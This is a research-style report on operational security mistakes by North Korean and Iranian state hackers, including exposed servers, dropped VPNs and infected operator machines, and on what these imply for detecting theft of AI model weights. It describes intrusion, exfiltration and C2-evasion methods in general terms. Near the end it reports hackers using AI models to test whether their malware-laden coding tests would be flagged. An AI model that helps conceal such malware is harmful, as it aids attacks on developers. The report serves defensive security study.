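# Operational security lapses that exposed North Korean and Iranian hackers, and what they imply for the theft of AI model weights

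## Who the operators are and what a lapse can expose

North Korea and Iran both employ hackers who break into foreign companies, governments and private accounts to steal secrets and, especially in North Korea's case, money. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the hackers' own mistakes. Operators have reused old servers, left folders of stolen files open on the web, infected their own work computers with malware, and registered accounts under identities that could be traced back to them. Outsiders have learned more from leaked internal files. Operational security (opsec) is whatever an operator does to keep others from observing their identity, tools and activity. A lapse is an avoidable mistake by the operator. If a rival service breaks into a reasonably well-kept system, that is a hostile breach rather than a lapse, though the published result can look much the same.

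This record matters for AI because hackers could steal a trained model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights file can run the model. Getting caught can mean several things, most of which don't involve the victim, so hackers who are often caught might still be able to steal such a file quietly.

### The groups and whom they work for

Most North Korean hacking traces back to one spy agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB). North Korea formed it in 2009 from the army's reconnaissance bureau and two offices of the ruling party, according to Collins's *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (2026). It formally belongs to the army but reports directly to Kim Jong-un. The agency's name may have changed, though most investigators still write RGB. The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025) reports that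 North Korea has begun to mention a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau". *Beyond Lazarus*, a map of the country's hacking units published by Sekoia and Kudelski Security in September 2026, treats this as the RGB's new name.

Lazarus is the best-known label for the bureau's hackers. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacker groups and their methods, links it to the attack that wiped computers at Sony Pictures in 2014. Andariel, an offshoot of Lazarus, mainly targets South Korean government agencies, the military and companies. Another offshoot, APT38, robs banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and took $81 million from the Bank of Bangladesh in 2016. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a security term for a patient and well-resourced intruder.) Kimsuky, a separate group, spies on people who work on Korean security, nuclear policy and sanctions.

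*Not So Lazarus* (Barnhart, Cantos and colleagues, 2022) places Kimsuky in the RGB's 5th Bureau and the Lazarus groups in a unit of the 3rd Bureau called Lab 110, though it qualifies the Lab 110 placements with "likely". Its chart is based on open sources, choices of target, malware and defectors' accounts. Governments have since backed part of it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also puts Andariel in the 3rd Bureau, and the US cyber-defence agency, CISA (2024), describes hackers there who take technical information from defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations for North Korea's weapons programmes. Stealing valuable technical files is therefore already ordinary work for part of the RGB. The US signals-intelligence agency, the NSA, adds that Kimsuky answers to an element of the RGB and that other North Korean hackers receive the data it steals, so the group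 that investigators catch may not be the one that uses the data.

The chain of command is least clear for Contagious Interview, a campaign that infects software developers through fake job interviews and coding tests. MITRE ATT&CK's *Contagious Interview* (2025) describes it as "North Korea–aligned" and active since 2023, but does not assign it to a bureau. DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) places it under Lazarus, which would put it under the RGB. Because AI companies employ many software developers, this is the North Korean operation most relevant to them.

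The two most important Iranian groups are Charming Kitten, also called APT35, and MuddyWater. Charming Kitten works for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that exists alongside Iran's regular army. MITRE ATT&CK's *Magic Hound* (2018), which uses that name for the same group, calls the link "likely". DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns*, which draws on leaked files, is more definite and names the IRGC's Intelligence Organization. The security firm CloudSEK gives a department number and a commander's name, but these details need confirmation from other sources. MuddyWater belongs to a rival service. In CISA's *Iranian Government Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations* (2022), American and British agencies call it a subordinate element of the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS).

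An Iranian operator may work for the state but draw a salary from a private firm. Recorded Future (2024), an intelligence firm, describes a web of contractors and front companies that serve the IRGC and share board members. It has also become less clear who works for whom since US and Israeli strikes hit senior parts of both the IRGC and the MOIS in late February 2026. Writing a few days later, Fokker and Fernández Provecho (2026), in *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*, could not say which operators were still active.

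### What a group name refers to

Researchers made these names up. MITRE ATT&CK defines a group as a cluster of activity that analysts track under a common name, and warns that one organisation's cluster may overlap only partly with another's. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, promotes activity in stages, from a cluster to a temporary group to a named actor. Its clusters start with the data from a single incident or investigation, and may grow, merge or break apart as analysts find more. *Uncovering ICS Threat Groups*, from the industrial security company Dragos, says it is a mistake to treat a group's name as a synonym for the people behind it. Dragos sorts activity by behaviour and accepts that several countries may turn out to be responsible for one of its groups.

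The group labels therefore change over time and differ between sources. CrowdStrike's *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) splits the firm's equivalent of Lazarus into one group of spies and two groups of cryptocurrency thieves. Sekoia and Kudelski Security count six groups under the old Lazarus umbrella. MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, the two catalogues that serve as data for *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), use different taxonomies. MITRE lists the name PurpleBravo under Contagious Interview, while Malpedia's *WageMole* gives it to North Koreans who take remote jobs under false identities. DomainTools treats the Iranian groups APT35 and APT42 as one, while MITRE lists them separately. Recorded Future (2024) tracks another cluster, GreenCharlie, that overlaps with Charming Kitten.

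Attribution means linking an intrusion to a group, a state or a named person, and it is usually firmer for the state than for the group. The three North Korean groups that CrowdStrike describes share tools and servers. A shared tool makes it harder to tell which group was responsible, but it still points to North Korea because all three work for its government. The exception is a false flag, where an operator plants evidence or adopts a disguise so that someone else is blamed.

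### An intrusion, step by step

The operator first rents a machine abroad that can't easily be traced to them. They use it as a command-and-control (C2) server, which sends orders to the malware and often collects what it steals. According to MITRE, Contagious Interview has rented servers from several commercial hosts and connected through Astrill VPN, a service that hides its customers' internet addresses. The hosting firm sees a payment, an email address and the internet address the customer logs in from. If the operator forgets to turn on the VPN even once, the hosting firm sees their real internet address.

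Internet scanners, which are services that connect to every public address they can and record the responses, can also detect the server. They may find an unusual port (Contagious Interview has used number 1224), a distinctive certificate or an open directory, which is a web server folder whose contents anyone can list and download. An investigator can then pivot, that is, search the scanner's records for other servers that share a feature with the known one. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe how the Iranian group APT34 used the same SSH key, a cryptographic key for remote logins, on several servers. Researchers observed the group setting up these servers before it had deployed any malware, when there was no victim to notice an attack.

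The operators next adopt a persona, a false identity for approaching targets, registering services or publishing stolen data. This gives the target a chance to detect the deception. NVISO's *Contagious Interview Actors Now Utilize JSON Storage Services for Malware Delivery* (2025) describes an approach from a supposed recruiter whose profile belonged to a medical doctor, offering work on a real-estate platform. A suspicious programmer would break off contact at that point. An investigator may later be able to link the persona to other activity, since its email address or photograph may turn up elsewhere.

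If the programmer continues, they download and run a demonstration project that contains the malware. Contagious Interview operators have asked candidates to switch off Docker, which would have isolated the test code from the rest of the computer. That request is another warning sign for the target. The target's employer may see an alert if the test runs on a company laptop with monitoring software, but will probably see nothing if it runs on a personal one.

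The intruder moves from the first machine towards whatever is worth stealing. In late 2024, one of the cryptocurrency groups that CrowdStrike tracks used a fake recruitment scheme to get malicious code into a European financial company. The group then moved into the company's cloud accounts, examined its access settings and diverted cryptocurrency to its own wallets. Such movement leaves traces in the victim's logs, such as a new administrator account, a login at an odd hour or an unexplained firewall rule. Few outsiders can see these traces, except perhaps the cloud provider. Intruders may also hide their activity. MITRE's entry on Charming Kitten describes operators who switched off event logging, disabled antivirus software and deleted mailbox export requests after copying the mailboxes.

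Exfiltration is the step that moves data out of the victim's network. Contagious Interview has sent stolen material to its C2 servers, to Dropbox, through Telegram and by FTP, an old transfer method that doesn't encrypt what it carries. The victim can see the outgoing traffic if someone is watching for it, and the hosting firm can see the data arriving. If the operator puts the stolen files in an open directory, which is about as bad a lapse as an operator can commit, anyone scanning the internet can see them too. But the victim learns of the lapse only if whoever finds the files opens them, recognises whose they are and gets in touch.

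The traces left by the last step depend on what was stolen. Owners of stolen cryptocurrency quickly notice that it is gone, and investigators can follow it. According to CrowdStrike, public reporting has tied several thefts of $52 million to $120 million to one group because the thieves reused wallets. Copying a document or mailbox leaves the original in place, so the last step may leave no visible trace unless the thief publishes the copy, sells it or acts on it in a way the owner can recognise.

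Operators can also expose themselves through their own mistakes. One who installs the wrong program may catch an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser data and files from an infected machine, and those records can reach researchers. Another may break into a honeypot, a decoy system set up to record what intruders do. Either mistake can reveal a great deal about the operator without necessarily revealing anything about a particular victim.

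Mistakes with servers, personas and the operator's own computer are therefore visible mostly to hosting firms, scanners and investigators. The victim's best chances to catch a careless operator come during entry, movement through the network and exfiltration, but only if the operator's mistake affects something the victim monitors.

### Four outcomes

Detection happens when the victim, or someone who then warns the victim, notices the intrusion. The time between the intruder's entry and that moment is the dwell time. Reports of "exposed" hackers tend to run together four outcomes:

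1. The victim notices during the theft, while there is still something to save. The dwell time has to be shorter than the time the intruder needs to get in, find the data and copy it out.
2. The victim learns afterwards, from its own logs or from an outsider.
3. Researchers attribute the work to a group. They may manage this from the server alone, without knowing who the victims were.
4. Someone identifies a named person.

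None of these requires the one before it, as an invented case shows. An operator named Ri rents a server with an email address that he also used on a site for freelance programmers, where he posted his photograph. Posing as a recruiter, he persuades an engineer at a Dutch pump manufacturer to run a coding test. He reaches the company's design files on the fourth day, finishes copying them by the ninth, deletes his tools and cancels the server. Nobody at the company notices. Fourteen months later, Ri installs a pirated video editor that contains an infostealer. His saved passwords, including those for the server account and the freelance site, end up in a collection that a researcher examines. The researcher publishes Ri's name, his photograph and the unit he works for. Nothing on Ri's computer refers to the pump manufacturer, so nobody contacts the company, and it still believes it has never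 been hacked.

Ri's opsec was terrible by any ordinary standard, yet the theft succeeded completely. If he had copied a model's weights instead, the researcher's work would have been just as good, and the developer would have lost the model fourteen months before that work appeared. The size of the file might have given the developer a better chance than the pump maker had, but Ri's email address would have had little to do with that.

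If an operator with habits like these reached a developer's model weights, would the habits reveal the theft, to whom, and when? The developer can prevent the loss only if it learns of the theft before the copy is complete. Learning later can still help it close the security gap, warn other companies or support an indictment, but it can't disable the thief's copy.

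## Exposed servers, reused infrastructure and revealed internet addresses

An attack server has to accept connections from hacked machines wherever they are, so it usually responds to anyone else who connects. Researchers can therefore study it without the victim's help. *Iranian APT Infrastructure in Focus* (2026), by Hunt.io, a company that scans the internet for such servers and sells its findings, lists 264 internet addresses for MuddyWater alone. This work has helped researchers much more than victims, because outsiders have mostly examined the evidence after the data was stolen.

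### From one known server to the next

The researcher starts with a server already tied to a group, often through a malware sample, and searches the scanners' records for other machines that share one of its unusual details. In *"Million OK !!!!" and the Naver Facade*, Hunt.io tracked suspected Kimsuky servers that returned the odd phrase "Million OK !!!!" to visitors. DeXpose's *APT43 (Kimsuky / Black Banshee) Infrastructure Hunting Report* starts from two Kimsuky addresses and searches for others with the same web header, certificate key or JARM value, a code calculated from a server's responses to a set of test connections.

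How much a match proves depends on why the two servers share the feature. Using a certificate requires its private key, so two machines with the same certificate probably have the same operator, unless someone has copied the certificate and key from one to the other. Investigators match files by their hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so two servers with the same file hash hold the same file. This is strong evidence of a shared operator if the file is a group's own malware, but very weak evidence if anyone can download it. A shared port number, which identifies the channel on which a machine accepts a connection, is almost no evidence on its own.

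Hunt.io gives the example of Dark Scepter, an Iranian group that overlaps with APT34. The group puts its command-and-control (C2) domains behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic and so hides the server behind it. But certificates list the domains they cover. Hunt.io searched its records for certificates with domain names like one it already knew, and found a match on a machine at an ordinary hosting firm. Searching for the title of a page on that machine, "Wonders Above", turned up two more servers, with five more domains between them. Apart from the first domain, all of this came from what the servers show to any visitor.

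Pivoting can lead to servers that haven't attacked anyone yet. Hunt.io's *Middle East Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2026) counts more than 1,350 active C2 servers at 98 hosting providers in the region between February and May 2026. It also claims that researchers have caught Iranian-linked operators preparing attacks weeks in advance. Hunt.io has a commercial interest in the claim, and its count isn't limited to state hackers, but the claim fits what researchers saw of APT34's servers. Defenders can block these servers' addresses early, but they usually can't tell from an address who the target will be.

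Open directories expose much more. An operator inside a victim's network often needs to fetch another tool, and the quickest way to supply it is to turn a folder on the attack server into a plain website. Python, a programming language already installed on many servers, does this with one command. If the operator runs the command in the wrong folder or forgets to stop it, visitors can download notes, logs and stolen data as well as the tools.

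### Twelve addresses, eight tunnels and a lot of free software

Hunt.io and the security firm Acronis combined these methods in a study of North Korean servers, *Inside DPRK Operations* (2025). One search began with a domain that Hunt.io already associated with Lazarus. The domain led to a server at Hostwinds, an American hosting company, whose certificate carried the name "hwc-hwp-7779700". Since January 2025, twelve addresses had presented a certificate with that name, all on the port that Windows uses for remote desktop sessions, in which a person logs in and operates the machine by hand. Hunt.io's malware records directly associated ten of the twelve with Lazarus malware, and further searches linked the other two to APT38, the offshoot that robs banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

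This is good evidence, but weaker than a shared private key, because the search matched only a name written in the certificate. Windows puts the computer's name there by default, so servers built from one copied disk image could all have the same name. If the hosting company made the image, unrelated customers' servers might have that name too. The ten malware matches make that unlikely, but Hunt.io assigned the malware labels itself, so they aren't an independent check.

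In the same study, Hunt.io and Acronis found eight servers offering an identical 10 MB copy of Fast Reverse Proxy (FRP) on port 9999. FRP is a free program that can carry traffic between a hacker and a hacked machine behind a firewall. The companies infer that a script set up the servers, most of which were with hosting firms in one region, and they acknowledge that several Chinese state groups use FRP. The uniform setup suggests a single operator, or perhaps several people following the same instructions. The attribution to Lazarus depends on a resemblance to its earlier campaigns, including the 2023 attack on the phone-software company 3CX, but an unrelated group using the same script would look much the same.

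The open directories in the study held more than 2 GB of files, mostly tools. Researchers at Hunt.io and Acronis found them by searching for two password-recovery programs that had appeared in a fake Nvidia-themed hiring test. A server in Dublin held 112 MB of password stealers and file-transfer software, and one in Singapore held more than 270 MB, including a full kit for controlling infected machines. A third, in Hong Kong, exposed 10,731 files totalling nearly 2 GB, including scanning tools, password stealers, and folders for screenshots and camera photographs. The researchers could not tell whether it was an operator's workspace or somebody's hacked Windows computer. They also warn that both password-recovery programs are legitimate software that many other attackers use, so their presence alone can't identify Lazarus.

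The study names no victims. Its scanner captured a new Linux version of Badcall, a Lazarus backdoor, on 3 November 2025, before other researchers began reporting related clues, but it is hard to say how far ahead of any victim that was. Acronis had a better view because its software runs on customers' own machines, where it detected the same backdoor and contact with several of the servers. Some of those customers may therefore have received an alert. The new Badcall also keeps a log of its progress on the infected computer, which an attentive owner could find.

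Kimsuky has used one rented server in Seoul since at least September 2020, according to Securitricks' *A Third Vultr Seoul Box* (2026), a summary of another researcher's work. Over 18 months the group pointed more than 60 domains at it, many of them imitating the South Korean web portal Naver or the national tax service. It also rotated through seven providers of domain services to avoid blocklists. Changing domains helps against defenders who block them by name, but a researcher can still link the domains by looking up the internet address they share.

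Directories can also record the theft itself. VPNCentral's *Suspected DPRK-linked intrusions hit crypto firms, steal cloud secrets* describes one that the research group Ctrl-Alt-Intel analysed. The intruder had used ordinary cloud administration tools to list a victim's storage, databases and access settings, then collected passwords and keys from configuration files. AI developers use the same kinds of tools, and this intruder's commands would have looked much like an administrator's.

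### The MuddyWater server

Hunt.io's 20 February 2026 profile of MuddyWater included a server that exposed thousands of files. A search for the hash of one of them, a tunnelling program called FMAPP.exe, found one new address that nobody had publicly reported. The server at that address also had an open directory, which held a home-made command-and-control program, more attack tools and files that referred to an engineering company in the United Arab Emirates. Hunt.io's scanner could still read the directory on 26 February.

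Ctrl-Alt-Intel published a fuller analysis of this server, *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), on 4 March. SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), a summary for defenders, lists three C2 frameworks, or sets of control software, that the operators built themselves: KeyC2, PersianC2 and ArenaC2. The targets were in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States, according to another summary, Securitricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026). The group scanned for systems with recently published flaws, quickly adopted public attack code and tried common passwords on many accounts.

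A script in the folder installed malware that Jack Lewis (2026), of the security firm JUMPSEC, named ChainShell. Ordinary malware carries the address of its C2 server inside it, so an operator may lose control of the infected machine once a hosting company shuts that server down. ChainShell looks up the address in a smart contract, a small program stored on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain is a public ledger copied across many computers, so no hosting company can delete an entry. To move to a new server, the operator changes the address in the contract. The malware can get the current address from any of ten services, so blocking one of them achieves little. The malware then opens an encrypted connection to the server and runs whatever code the server sends.

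MuddyWater had a channel that defenders would find very hard to cut, but it left its installer in a public folder. The public ledger is also a drawback for the operator, because anyone who knows which contract the malware consults can look up the same address.

ChainShell probably came from outside MuddyWater. JUMPSEC attributes it to TAG-150, a Russian-speaking criminal group that sells malware, and describes MuddyWater as a customer. The code contains Russian text and won't run on computers with Russian settings, so someone who found it on a victim's machine might reasonably have blamed Russian criminals. But the exposed server also held attack code with Persian comments and lists of Israeli addresses, which pointed to Iran. Its command history showed an operator testing two ports that the rented malware uses. Check Point, another security firm, had been more cautious about whether MuddyWater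 was a customer. JUMPSEC's case for attributing the server to MuddyWater is strong, though one of its three grounds is Ctrl-Alt-Intel's earlier attribution.

It is unclear how many victims already knew about the intrusions. By 2 March, two days before Ctrl-Alt-Intel published, a researcher who writes as k3yp0d had monitoring data from inside a victim's network, and used it to connect MuddyWater with the criminal malware. k3yp0d (2026) explains in *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly* that the data was internal and could not be shared. Security software had therefore recorded at least some of the activity and an analyst had understood it, but this doesn't establish that the victim had. There is no sign that the other organisations had noticed anything before the server became public. Ctrl-Alt-Intel could analyse the group's exfiltration methods because the operators had already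 used them.

Publication also didn't stop MuddyWater. JUMPSEC found new installers from 11 March and fresh malware samples from 16 March. On 20 March a newly made decoy document was still contacting the group's servers.

### The server used against Oman

The Omani case gives the clearest view of an intrusion in progress. On 8 April 2026 Hunt.io's scanner found an open directory on a rented server in the United Arab Emirates. It contained scripts for attacking the mail servers of Oman's tax authority and its VIP air transport fleet, along with signs of password guessing against a police visa website. Two days later the scanner found another folder on the same machine, with 211 files in orderly subfolders, including C2 programs, session logs, stolen data and a text file listing the server's ports and the commands for copying data out. Hunt.io's *Iranian-Nexus Operation Against Oman's Government*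 (2026) reconstructs the attack from these files.

The operator had placed a web shell, a small page that runs commands for anyone who knows its address, on a test site belonging to the Ministry of Justice and Legal Affairs. According to the logs, a session began at 03:00 UTC on 10 April. The operator examined the machine and the surrounding network, mapped the databases and took particular interest in court judgments and case files. The operator then extracted the website's user table, whose 26,596 records included staff email addresses and login credentials, and copied the parts of Windows that store password hashes.

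File names on the server refer to twelve government bodies. For most of them, the evidence shows only that they were targeted, although Hunt.io wrote in its headline that twelve ministries were hit. Hunt.io found no indication that the attacks on the two mail servers worked. A file of browser cookies suggests that the operator logged in to the police visa site, but the Ministry of Justice is the only body with a clearly documented theft.

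Hunt.io also declines to name a group. The attack tools resemble those of APT34 and MuddyWater, but others can use them too. The case for Iran rests partly on neighbouring servers registered on the same day. A related machine hosted a copy of Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language news outlet based in Amsterdam, under an Iranian domain. Hunt.io assumes these servers are connected to the intrusion but has not confirmed it. Researchers were less sure of the culprit here than with the twelve Lazarus addresses, but this time they knew the victim and how many records were stolen.

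The ministry probably did not know about the theft. However, Microsoft's antivirus program blocked the operator's attempt to create a scheduled task disguised as a browser update, which would have given the ministry a clue if anyone was looking at the alerts. Cyber Security News' *Iranian-Nexus Operation Targets Oman Ministries* attributes the discovery to the open directory and rules out a tip or breach notification. The server's contents are the only public evidence of the theft.

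Hunt.io's scanner recorded the first folder two days before the user table was stolen. The scripts named their targets, so in principle a person who read that capture at once could have warned the Omani government in time to save at least those records. But scanners capture far more than anyone reads on the same day, and the reader would also have had to reach an official able to act within 48 hours. Hunt.io published its account after 24 April, at least two weeks after the theft, and did not mention any warning to Oman.

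Victims of destructive attacks already know they were attacked, so they don't need a warning of this kind. Hunt.io's *Ababil of Minab Exposed* (2026) describes another open server, which held about 5 GB of data stolen by a pro-Iranian group. The group had already publicly claimed its attacks, including a breach of Los Angeles County's transport authority that Hunt.io describes as confirmed. Another firm had documented deleted databases and wiped backups at four victims. Someone who wanted to steal a file secretly would avoid both the public claims and the destruction.

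### When the VPN drops

Unlike a shared certificate, a revealed address can connect a server directly to a place. At a cyber-security conference in New York in January 2015, James Comey, then director of the FBI, cited revealed addresses to defend the bureau's claim that North Korea had attacked Sony Pictures. He said the hackers had nearly always used intermediary servers to send emails and post statements, but had connected directly several times, either because they forgot or because something failed. The FBI then saw addresses that, according to Comey, only North Koreans used. The hackers cut the connection quickly when they noticed.

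The FBI didn't publish the logs, so outsiders couldn't check Comey's account. The slips he described also came from the hackers' messages and public statements. Sony had known about the attack since 24 November 2014, when a threatening image appeared on employees' screens and its computers stopped working, and the revealed addresses helped to identify who had done it.

A similar slip followed an intrusion at JumpCloud in 2023. JumpCloud makes software that companies use to manage their employees' computers, so it offered a way into its customers' networks. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigated the break-in at one customer and published its findings that July. The operators normally connected through a commercial VPN and then through their own relay servers. Sometimes they skipped the VPN, and Mandiant saw them connect to a relay from a block of addresses in Pyongyang. North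 Korea has only about a thousand public internet addresses, so this is much stronger evidence than an address in a larger country would be.

The VPN lapse did not help with detection, however, because the customer's logs would have shown the relay's address instead of the one in Pyongyang. JumpCloud discovered the intrusion when it noticed unusual activity on an internal system on 27 June, five days after the phishing email that it identified as the start. It would have had the same chance of noticing that activity if the operators had used their VPN without mistakes.

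BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, described a third case in May 2025. Someone on LinkedIn had asked an employee to run the code for a supposed project. The employee recognised the trick and told the security team, which analysed the code. The malware sent details of each infected computer to an online database that the operators had not properly protected, so BitMEX could read it. The operators had evidently tested the malware on their own machines, which also appeared in the database. Most of those entries showed VPN addresses, but one showed what BitMEX took to be an operator's real internet address, in Jiaxing, China.

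BitMEX did not need the lapse to stop the attack, because its employee had already done so before the lapse was discovered. A Chinese address is also harder to interpret than one in Pyongyang, because North Korean operators often work abroad. Cybersecurity Help's *North Korean hackers exploit Russian internet infrastructure to fuel scams* reports that Trend Micro has linked some of their activity to address ranges in the Russian city of Khabarovsk and the border village of Khasan. BitMEX could connect the Chinese address to North Korea because it appeared among the malware's test records. In an ordinary server log, it would have looked like any other Chinese internet user's address.

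Hackers' VPN addresses have some value to defenders even when the VPN works as intended. Silent Push's *Astrill VPN* reports that the firm obtained logs from Lazarus servers and found 27 Astrill addresses in records the operators created while testing their setup. Kudelski Security's *DPRK fake IT workers inside their evolving network infrastructure* adds that North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names appear to share some VPN addresses with the hacking teams. Since many innocent customers use the same services, such an address is only a hint. But companies can look for it in their own login records while an intruder is still inside, whereas an address that connected only to a relay server wouldn't appear there.

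### Why operators leave so much in the open

Hunt.io and Acronis say operators use open directories because they can put tools on a victim's machine quickly and with little effort. They also describe the FRP servers as inexpensive and short-lived. If a server costs little and a script can build the next one, losing it hardly matters. Hunt.io says that operators have typically moved on by the time an address becomes widely known. On this view the carelessness is reasonable, because it saves the operators time on every intrusion and exposes servers they have nearly finished using.

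The bargain explains open folders of tools fairly well. It explains the Omani server less well, because supplying tools to a victim doesn't require exposing session logs and stolen records. It also doesn't fit a server that Kimsuky has kept for more than five years, or Charming Kitten's response when its internal files leaked. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* found that the group left live servers and working passwords accessible for weeks after the leak, when a group that treated its servers as disposable would have shut them down.

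Perhaps these operators don't expect anyone to be watching. The Omani server's C2 program recorded every request it received, so internet scanners appeared in the same log as the hacked ministry. Its operator either didn't read those entries or didn't care about them. The Sony hackers, by contrast, cut a direct connection as soon as they noticed it, and Kimsuky works hard to stay off blocklists. The operators seem to guard against anything that would interrupt their current work or lead straight to North Korea, but give little thought to strangers reading their files. The problem isn't limited to these two countries. Less than two weeks after the MuddyWater report, Ctrl-Alt-Intel published one on a similar blunder by Fancy Bear, a Russian espionage group.

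Operators who accept exposure to save time could decide to spend a few more hours on an unusually valuable target and rent a clean server with no public folder. Those who don't realise that anyone is looking would probably make their usual mistakes there too. Even if a stranger noticed those mistakes, they would have to warn the victim before the copy was complete.

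## Operators watched at work: infected machines and traps

A scanner records only what an attack server exposes publicly. Seeing the operators' own computers reveals much more, including what they say to one another, what they choose to steal and which victims they can still access. Researchers have been able to see this because some operators infected their own machines and others fell for decoys that researchers had built for them.

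### Twenty-two months inside Contagious Interview

Vangelis Stykas, a Greek researcher and chief technology officer of the security company Kumio, says he spent about 22 months inside the systems behind Contagious Interview, the fake-job campaign against software developers. He presented his findings on 6 August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, and WIRED reported them at about the same time. In *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76 dates Stykas's entry to around October 2024 and says Stykas apparently kept his access until the talk.

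*Two Years Behind Enemy Lines* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Stykas gained access to several of the group's command servers. Stykas hasn't explained how he got into them. Some operators had also infected their own computers with malware, which let him into their workstations and their conversations on the chat services Slack and Discord. cyberwarrior76 treats these infections as the way into the servers too, which goes further than Antipov's account. The difference affects how much of the exposure to blame on carelessness. Infecting your own work computer is a lapse, but if Stykas broke into the servers some other way, that part of the exposure may have been a hostile breach.

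At least some operators must have run malware on computers they also used for their real work. The campaign's malware copies browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, login keys, configuration files and screenshots from whatever machine it runs on. Operators who change the code have to run it somewhere to test it. On a spare computer with nothing else on it, the malware would find nothing worth reading, but Stykas got into workstations and team chats.

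Testing may not explain every infection. An operator could open a colleague's booby-trapped project by mistake, or pick up a stranger's infostealer along with some pirated software. But a separate machine for risky files would have contained those accidents too. A virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can wipe after each test, is free to set up. These operators evidently understand isolation, since they ask job candidates to switch off Docker.

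### What the figures count

News reports mostly led with 1,640 hacked companies. cyberwarrior76 separates that figure from several others that measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 96,000 | Developers' computers that ran one of the campaign's malicious software packages |
| 1,640 | Companies in 57 countries that Stykas inferred were affected, from data on the attackers' systems |
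| More than 1,500 | Machines that Stykas examined in detail |
| 700 to 800 | Companies whose exposure he judged severe, such as full control of a server or access to cryptocurrency keys |
| More than 175 | Organisations with stolen credentials that he or others verified as still working |
| 99 | Organisations contacted to warn them |

The 1,640 figure depends on what Stykas meant by "affected". When cyberwarrior76 wrote, Stykas had published no definition, slides, white paper or list of technical indicators. A developer's laptop often holds passwords for suppliers and former clients, so a loose definition could count companies whose networks the intruders never entered. The figure of 700 to 800 describes what the operators could have done with their access and doesn't establish that they did it.

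The working credentials are the best evidence that victims hadn't noticed the intrusions. A company normally changes a password it knows was stolen, so a password that still works suggests the company doesn't know, although it may have found the intrusion and missed one account. Dividing 175 by 1,640 gives about 11%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the share of victims that hadn't noticed. The other 89% may not have noticed either, because Stykas hasn't published how many companies' credentials he checked.

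In an earlier draft, cyberwarrior76 misread the drop from 96,000 computers to 1,500 as a sign that the operators had a backlog of stolen passwords, which would have given victims some time to react. cyberwarrior76 withdrew the argument after learning that the 1,500 was one researcher's workload.

Independent evidence from the security firm SentinelOne makes the general scale of Stykas's total look plausible. SentinelOne found log files that the operators had accidentally exposed on several Contagious Interview servers, and identified more than 230 people affected from January to March 2025. At that pace, the campaign would affect about 1,700 people in 22 months. That estimate counts people rather than companies, and SentinelOne thinks the true number is much higher.

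Stykas named about a dozen of the organisations, including Boston Children's Hospital, the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Uniswap Labs, the phone maker Oppo, Italy's judicial council and part of the Flemish government. According to Privacy Guides' *North Korean Hackers Breached Over 1,600 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), he chose organisations that he thought had handled his warning well and had probably fixed the problem. We therefore can't infer from these cases how a typical victim responded.

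Even these organisations didn't all accept his account. *This major smartphone maker just turned up in a list* (Android Authority, 2026) notes that several didn't respond to WIRED's questions. *North Korean Hacking Group Breached by US Security Firm* (2026), in the US edition of the Korean business daily Herald Economy, adds that some denied any harm or said they had no evidence of a North Korean link. Coinbase and Boston Children's Hospital found a narrower exposure than the headlines implied, and traced it to a contractor's or personal device rather than their own networks.

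A narrower exposure of this kind can still be serious. Antipov reports that Stykas found one contractor with keys to 30 organisations. If that contractor ran a fake coding test on a home laptop, none of the 30 would have seen the infection, and each could notice only later, if someone used its key suspiciously.

### Two failures to notice

The operators don't seem to have noticed Stykas in their systems, even as they lost access to one company after another. Victims were already cleaning up by March 2026, according to cyberwarrior76. The operators may not have found the losses suspicious, since developers change jobs and companies replace passwords for ordinary reasons. cyberwarrior76 also considers whether the North Koreans knew about Stykas and controlled what he saw. That seems unlikely, because they probably wouldn't have let him see real access that the companies could then shut off.

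Some operators in the same campaign do watch their servers. OffSeq's *Hunting Lazarus* summarises a five-day investigation in January 2026, which began with malware in a cryptocurrency project on Upwork, a freelancing site. The servers took measurably longer to answer some guesses at an access code than others, so the investigator could identify valid codes by timing the replies. The investigator found three active campaigns. The operators responded while the investigator was still probing.

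Stykas was inside the campaign's systems that same month. The simplest explanation for the difference is that guessing codes sends a server a stream of strange requests, while someone with working access can read files without disrupting anything. Contagious Interview may also consist of several teams, some more alert than others. If Stykas copied all of the roughly five terabytes he studied, he averaged about 7.5 GB a day, and the operators apparently didn't notice, although they copy other people's data for a living.

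The victims had a similar problem, since an operator with an employee's password looks much like the employee. Some of the operators' lapses should have made them easier to detect. Web requests from InvisibleFerret, one of their malware programs, carry the label "python-requests/2.25.1", the default for an old version of a common programming tool. cyberwarrior76 says this makes the traffic trivial to identify. It may be harder at a software company, where legitimate scripts use the same tool, but defenders can still search for the outdated version number. The operators also packed stolen files into archives with the fixed password "2024". These clues were available on victims' machines and networks, yet stolen credentials for more than 175 organisations still worked.

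The operators take more care over what a victim might notice. The security firm Expel has studied HexagonalRodent, a related North Korean team that targets individual cryptocurrency developers. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026) reports that members of the team asked American AI models to check their coding tests for malware. Expel thinks they wanted to see whether a candidate who did the same would get a warning. The team also used ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor, which left records with companies that were likely to cooperate with investigators. After Expel told the companies about the team, Cursor blocked accounts and OpenAI found a small number of accounts with limited use.

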